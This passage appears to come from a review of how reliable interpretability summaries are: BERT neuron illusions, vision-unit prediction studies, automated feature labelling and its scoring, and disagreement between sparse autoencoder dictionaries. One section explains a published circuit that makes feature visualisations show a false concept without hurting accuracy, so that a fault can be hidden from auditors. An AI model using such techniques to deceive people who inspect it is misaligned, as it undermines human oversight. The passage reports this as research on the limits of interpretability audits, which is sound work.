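For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. In a dataset of Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described events. In novels, they described someone taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each set suggests a clear meaning, but the three meanings are unrelated.

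To measure how common this is, pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained top sentences or random ones. Some sets came from random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of neurons.

| Set of ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 82% | 18% |
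| Random sentences | 14% | 38% |

Neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets. Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear theme among the top examples is poor evidence that the network uses a feature to represent that theme.

Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three reasons for the illusion. The datasets occupy separate regions of BERT's embedding space, so the top sentences from one rarely resemble those from another. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest out in any direction are often neighbours with a shared theme. Finally, some people see patterns more readily than others, and the annotators' averages ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per set.

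Some patterns did hold across datasets. The researchers checked whether each of 915 common words and word parts became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's value rose. Within a single dataset, this was true of 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs. Only 1.9% of pairs showed such a trend in all four datasets, but chance alone would produce almost none.

"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" recommends checking an interpretation on several datasets. This applies to SHIFT, whose developers judged features partly by passages from a general text collection, although the classifier read biographies. It applies less directly to FIND, whose summaries come from the classifier's own training texts and become doubtful only when the classifier is used on different data. The BERT experiment also used the model without fine-tuning it for any task, and features fine-tuned for particular classes may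 be more consistent.

### Predicting a unit's response from example pictures

A person who has seen a correct summary of a feature should be able to predict how the feature responds to a new input. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this on 767 units from nine image models. Participants saw nine pictures that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it least, and chose which of two new pictures would activate it more. The researchers collected more than 130,000 answers and kept the 76,000 that passed their quality checks.

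When the two new pictures were also extreme cases, participants answered correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Larger and newer models were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old.

The researchers then made the task harder for two of the models by keeping the same example pictures but choosing less extreme new pictures, from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of a unit's values. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile and continued to fall at the lower percentiles. Units that were easy to predict in the first test did not reliably stay easy.

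This is the strongest evidence that top examples give little information about weaker activations. The units' values tapered off smoothly, with no separate group of harder pictures, so Zimmermann and colleagues expected the same behaviour on those pictures. Most activations in a classifier are ordinary values like these. However, the participants saw whole pictures and might have done better if the relevant parts had been cropped or marked.

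### Visualisations that a developer can fake

Some summaries use feature visualisations, which are artificial pictures made by a program that starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise a unit's value. In the experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, these pictures helped people less than real photographs did, and accuracy fell almost to chance in the harder test.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations show almost anything. They built a small circuit around a unit *F* that responds to feathers and a unit *D* that responds to doughnuts. A third unit, *E*, is trained to output 1 for natural photographs and 0 for artificial pictures. The circuit's output amounts to

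*A* = ReLU(*D* − *kE*) + ReLU(*F* − *k*(1 − *E*))

where *k* is a large constant, such as 100. For a photograph of feathers with *D* = 0 and *F* = 7, *E* is 1, so the first term is zero and *A* is 7. During visualisation *E* is 0, which removes the second term and leaves *A* equal to *D*. The network therefore still recognises feathers, but the visualisation shows a doughnut.

The researchers installed such circuits for the whole last layer of an image classifier, and its accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With another method, they made all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 produce nearly identical visualisations without changing the network's accuracy. A company could use either method to hide a fault from an outside auditor.

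They also tested an unmanipulated network. If a visualisation for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations it produced were no more similar to those for cat photographs than the activations for photographs of other classes were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

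The paper includes a proof that extreme examples are not enough. Suppose a unit's values lie between 0 and 1, and someone knows only which inputs produce these two extremes. Guessing 0.5 for every other input is never wrong by more than 0.5. Without strong assumptions about the unit, no other method guarantees a smaller error, because many different functions share the same extremes. The proof concerns the worst case, and real units may be easier to predict. A summary that covers thousands of inputs, as FIND's do, also contains far more information than two extremes.

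### How language models write labels

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with people would cost about $25,000, by Zimmermann and colleagues' estimate. Sparse autoencoders typically have between 16,384 and 262,144 features, according to *DECODE* (2026), a paper on faults in automatic labelling. Researchers therefore have language models write the summaries as short text labels. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a widely used procedure:

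1. Record every feature's values on ten million tokens of text. A token is a word or part of a word.
2. For each feature, choose 40 passages of 32 tokens in which it is active, and mark the active tokens and their values.
3. Ask a language model to describe the pattern in a phrase or sentence.
4. Give the label to another language model, the scorer, and test how well it can predict the feature's behaviour on other passages.

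Labelling a million features this way costs about $200. Here too, the choice of passages affects the labels. When Paulo and colleagues used only the passages that activated a feature most strongly, the labels were concise but did not cover the feature's weaker activations. Taking passages evenly from the whole activation range sometimes produced labels too vague to be useful.

The scorer can be tested in several ways:

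| Method | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Simulation | How well the scorer predicts the feature's value at every token, as a correlation with the real values |
| Detection | How often it correctly judges whether a passage activates the feature |
| Fuzzing | How often it correctly judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature |
| Intervention scoring | How well the label fits the text that the model writes after someone changes the feature |

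Only intervention scoring measures a feature's effect, which is what matters to a developer who wants to disable the feature. One feature in the language model Gemma 2 9B made the model produce words about reputation, but no simple description fitted the texts that activated it, and its detection score was only 0.6.

A newer approach uses repeated experiments to find a label instead of requesting one once. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an agent that proposes a label, tests it and refines it, and can then rank the candidates by detection, fuzzing and other scores. The quality of these scores limits the quality of the result.

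### What label scores show

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) labelled all the features of two autoencoders, about 32,000 in each, and tested each label on 100 passages that activated the feature and 100 that did not. The average detection score was 0.72, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. A quarter of the labels scored below 0.62 and a quarter above 0.8. The typical label is therefore informative but far from complete.

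van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, found similar averages for the small language model Pythia-160M. Across four text collections, mean detection scores ranged from 0.655 to 0.688 and mean simulation scores from 0.567 to 0.705. They then asked whether the same features score well each time, using the intraclass correlation:

reliability = variation between features / (variation between features + variation within features)

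Reliability near 1 means that some features consistently score higher than others, and the researchers call anything below 0.5 poor. When they drew different example passages from the same collection, the reliability of detection scores was 0.18 for Pythia-160M and 0.07 for a larger model, Apertus-8B. For simulation scores it was slightly below zero. The ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten highest-scoring in another about as much as two randomly chosen sets of ten would.

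Scores also changed between text collections. Some of this variation may be legitimate, since a feature can have a clear meaning in encyclopedia articles and none in computer code, but scores differed even between two collections of general web text. Rewording a label had little effect on detection and simulation scores. Average scores can therefore describe a whole dictionary reasonably well, but a developer can't use a single score to decide which labels to trust.

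Test items can also give away the answer. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website of feature labels. In passages that activate the feature, the software marks only the strongly active tokens, 1.9 on average. In the other passages, it marks a fixed number of tokens based on a broader count, averaging 3.6. A rule that was given this fixed number and only counted marks, without using the label, had an accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language-model scorers. On 500 other features, a version that was not given the number was still more accurate than the scorers, at 0.902 compared with 0.844.

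The number of marks is a spurious cue in the test. Chen found no sign that the language models used it, and removing the cues from the marks did not change the scores of the one model that was retested. The labels may therefore be as accurate as their scores indicate, but a high score alone does not prove it.

A better test compares each feature's label with one taken from another feature. Chen cut passages at random positions and had a scorer use the labels to predict the values of 49 features. The average correlation between predicted and real values was 0.331 with the right label and 0.013 with another feature's label, so the labels clearly contain information about their features. A correlation of 0.331 corresponds to only about 11% of the variation in a feature's values, but a better scorer might extract more from the same labels.

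### Different dictionaries from the same data

Even a perfect label describes only a feature that the autoencoder happened to learn. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting values. They matched each feature with its closest counterpart in the other autoencoder and counted it as shared if the cosine similarity between the two was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder directions.

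By this measure, the autoencoders for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and those for Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, shared 30%. Among nine autoencoders for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others.

Features that appeared in only one training run had lower detection scores on average, but some had excellent labels. One, with a score of 0.865, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its nearest counterpart responded to fragments inside longer words. Such features can be real patterns that would not have appeared in another training run.

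Smaller dictionaries shared more features, as did autoencoders trained with a sparsity loss instead of a fixed number of active features. Earlier studies had found more than 90% overlap in some of these cases. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a complete list of what the model uses. Combining several autoencoders, as Gadgil and colleagues did, makes it more likely that a spurious cue has its own feature.

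The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that a feature can recur in every run and still have the wrong label, so agreement between dictionaries does not prove that its label is correct.

### Clear labels and effective features

The survey also distinguishes three claims that researchers often conflate, although each needs its own evidence. A feature may predict whether a text is positive, it may let someone steer the model towards positive text, or the model may use it to classify a text as positive.

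*Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a feature has both a clear label and a strong effect. The researchers trained an autoencoder with 65,536 features on the image model CLIP. A program matched each feature to the best of 1,197 concepts, and the quality of the match was the feature's interpretability score. To measure steerability, the researchers gave a blank white image to LLaVA, a language model that receives pictures through CLIP. They set the feature to a fixed value and asked LLaVA to name in one word what the image showed. The steerability score was the similarity between this word and the feature's concept.

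| | Steerability above average | Steerability below average |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability above average | 18.84% | 19.87% |
| Interpretability below average | 25.03% | 36.26% |

The paper concludes that most features are of little practical use because they lack at least one of the two properties. But the averages are arbitrary thresholds, and others would give a different share. The weak relation between the two properties is more informative. Of the features with above-average interpretability, 49% also had above-average steerability, compared with 41% of the rest. If the properties were unrelated, 17% of all features would have had both, slightly less than the actual 18.84%. A clear label is therefore weak evidence that changing the feature will have the expected effect.

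This test strengthens features. Strengthening a feature can produce a word even if disabling it may make little difference to a classifier's output. A feature with a strong effect would also score poorly if its label were wrong.

The autoencoder had features for 96.3% of the 1,197 concepts, but for only 72.8% and 55.3% of the concepts in two larger sets related to ImageNet, the image collection it was trained on. Kulkarni and colleagues propose removing weak features and adding new ones trained to represent concepts chosen by the user. This helps only with cues that a developer already suspects.

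### Changing one thing in a picture

Most of these tests check whether a feature is active when a concept is present. A feature would also pass if it responded to something else that usually appears with the concept. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) addressed this problem in two steps.

First, they used photographs in which people had marked objects or properties of birds, such as a striped breast. For each concept, they looked for the features whose activity best matched these annotations. They then used an image-editing model to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as a street scene with and without an umbrella. After checks by a classifier and by people, 2,933 pairs of bird pictures and 2,534 pairs of scenes remained. A good feature should switch off when its concept disappears and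 on when it appears.

Suppose a feature is labelled "sports ball" and is active in 90 of 100 pictures with balls. If it is still active in 80 of them after the balls are edited out, its response score is 0.10. If it is active in only five, the score is 0.85. One real feature needs this kind of test. It was the best match for "sports ball", but its four top pictures all showed tennis, and one contained no visible ball.

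For one common type of autoencoder, trained on the bird photographs, the match with human annotations improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 features, but the response to edited pictures peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. Other types showed this pattern more weakly or not at all. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size.

Concepts were also often split across features. For every type of autoencoder, groups of up to three features matched the annotations better than the single best feature did. A developer who disables only the feature with the clearest label may therefore leave part of the concept in place.

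The researchers also checked the measures on untrained autoencoders and random activity. Their own two scores dropped clearly, but an existing measure of whether features have a single meaning hardly changed, so a good result on that measure is weak evidence. The new test still needs human annotations, so it can't cover cues that nobody suspects.

### Is a rough summary good enough?

One defence of feature summaries is that they only have to be accurate enough to help a developer choose a useful intervention. For example, the label "heart surgery" is too narrow for a feature that responds to all surgery, but a developer would keep the feature either way. An error matters when it changes the decision, as it could for the made-up feature that also responds to "his practice".

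Some evidence for this view comes from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which used labels that a language model wrote from only ten passages that activated a feature and ten that did not. Jiang and colleagues compared sets of texts with known differences, such as film descriptions from different genres, and took the five features whose frequency differed most. Another language model gave 1 point if the labels matched the known difference, 0.5 if they were related and 0 otherwise. The average score was 0.75 for film genres and 0.8 for differences in tone. For messier data, they first relabelled the top 200 features to reduce the number of bad labels. However, they used the labels to describe texts, whereas a developer who disables features has to know how the classifier uses them.

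The correction experiments are more direct evidence. People's judgements of word clouds in FIND and of sparse features in SHIFT were good enough to improve several classifiers. But accuracy still mattered, since the rankings failed on restaurant reviews for FIND's recurrent networks, whose word clouds may have been inaccurate.

None of these experiments varied only the quality of the summaries. A direct test would take one classifier with a known spurious cue and give different groups of people different summaries of the same features: the top ten examples, examples from the whole range of values, automatic labels, and labels shuffled between features. Each group would choose which features to disable without being told about the cue. The researchers would then refit the output layer and measure accuracy on inputs where the cue contradicts the class. As a control, they would repeat this with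 randomly chosen features disabled.

If the top ten examples led to corrections as good as those from the fuller summaries, the defence would hold for that classifier. If shuffled labels did as well as the original ones, the labels' content could not have caused the improvement. The same data would show whether labels with higher detection or simulation scores lead to better decisions, which is the main reason for a developer to care about those scores.
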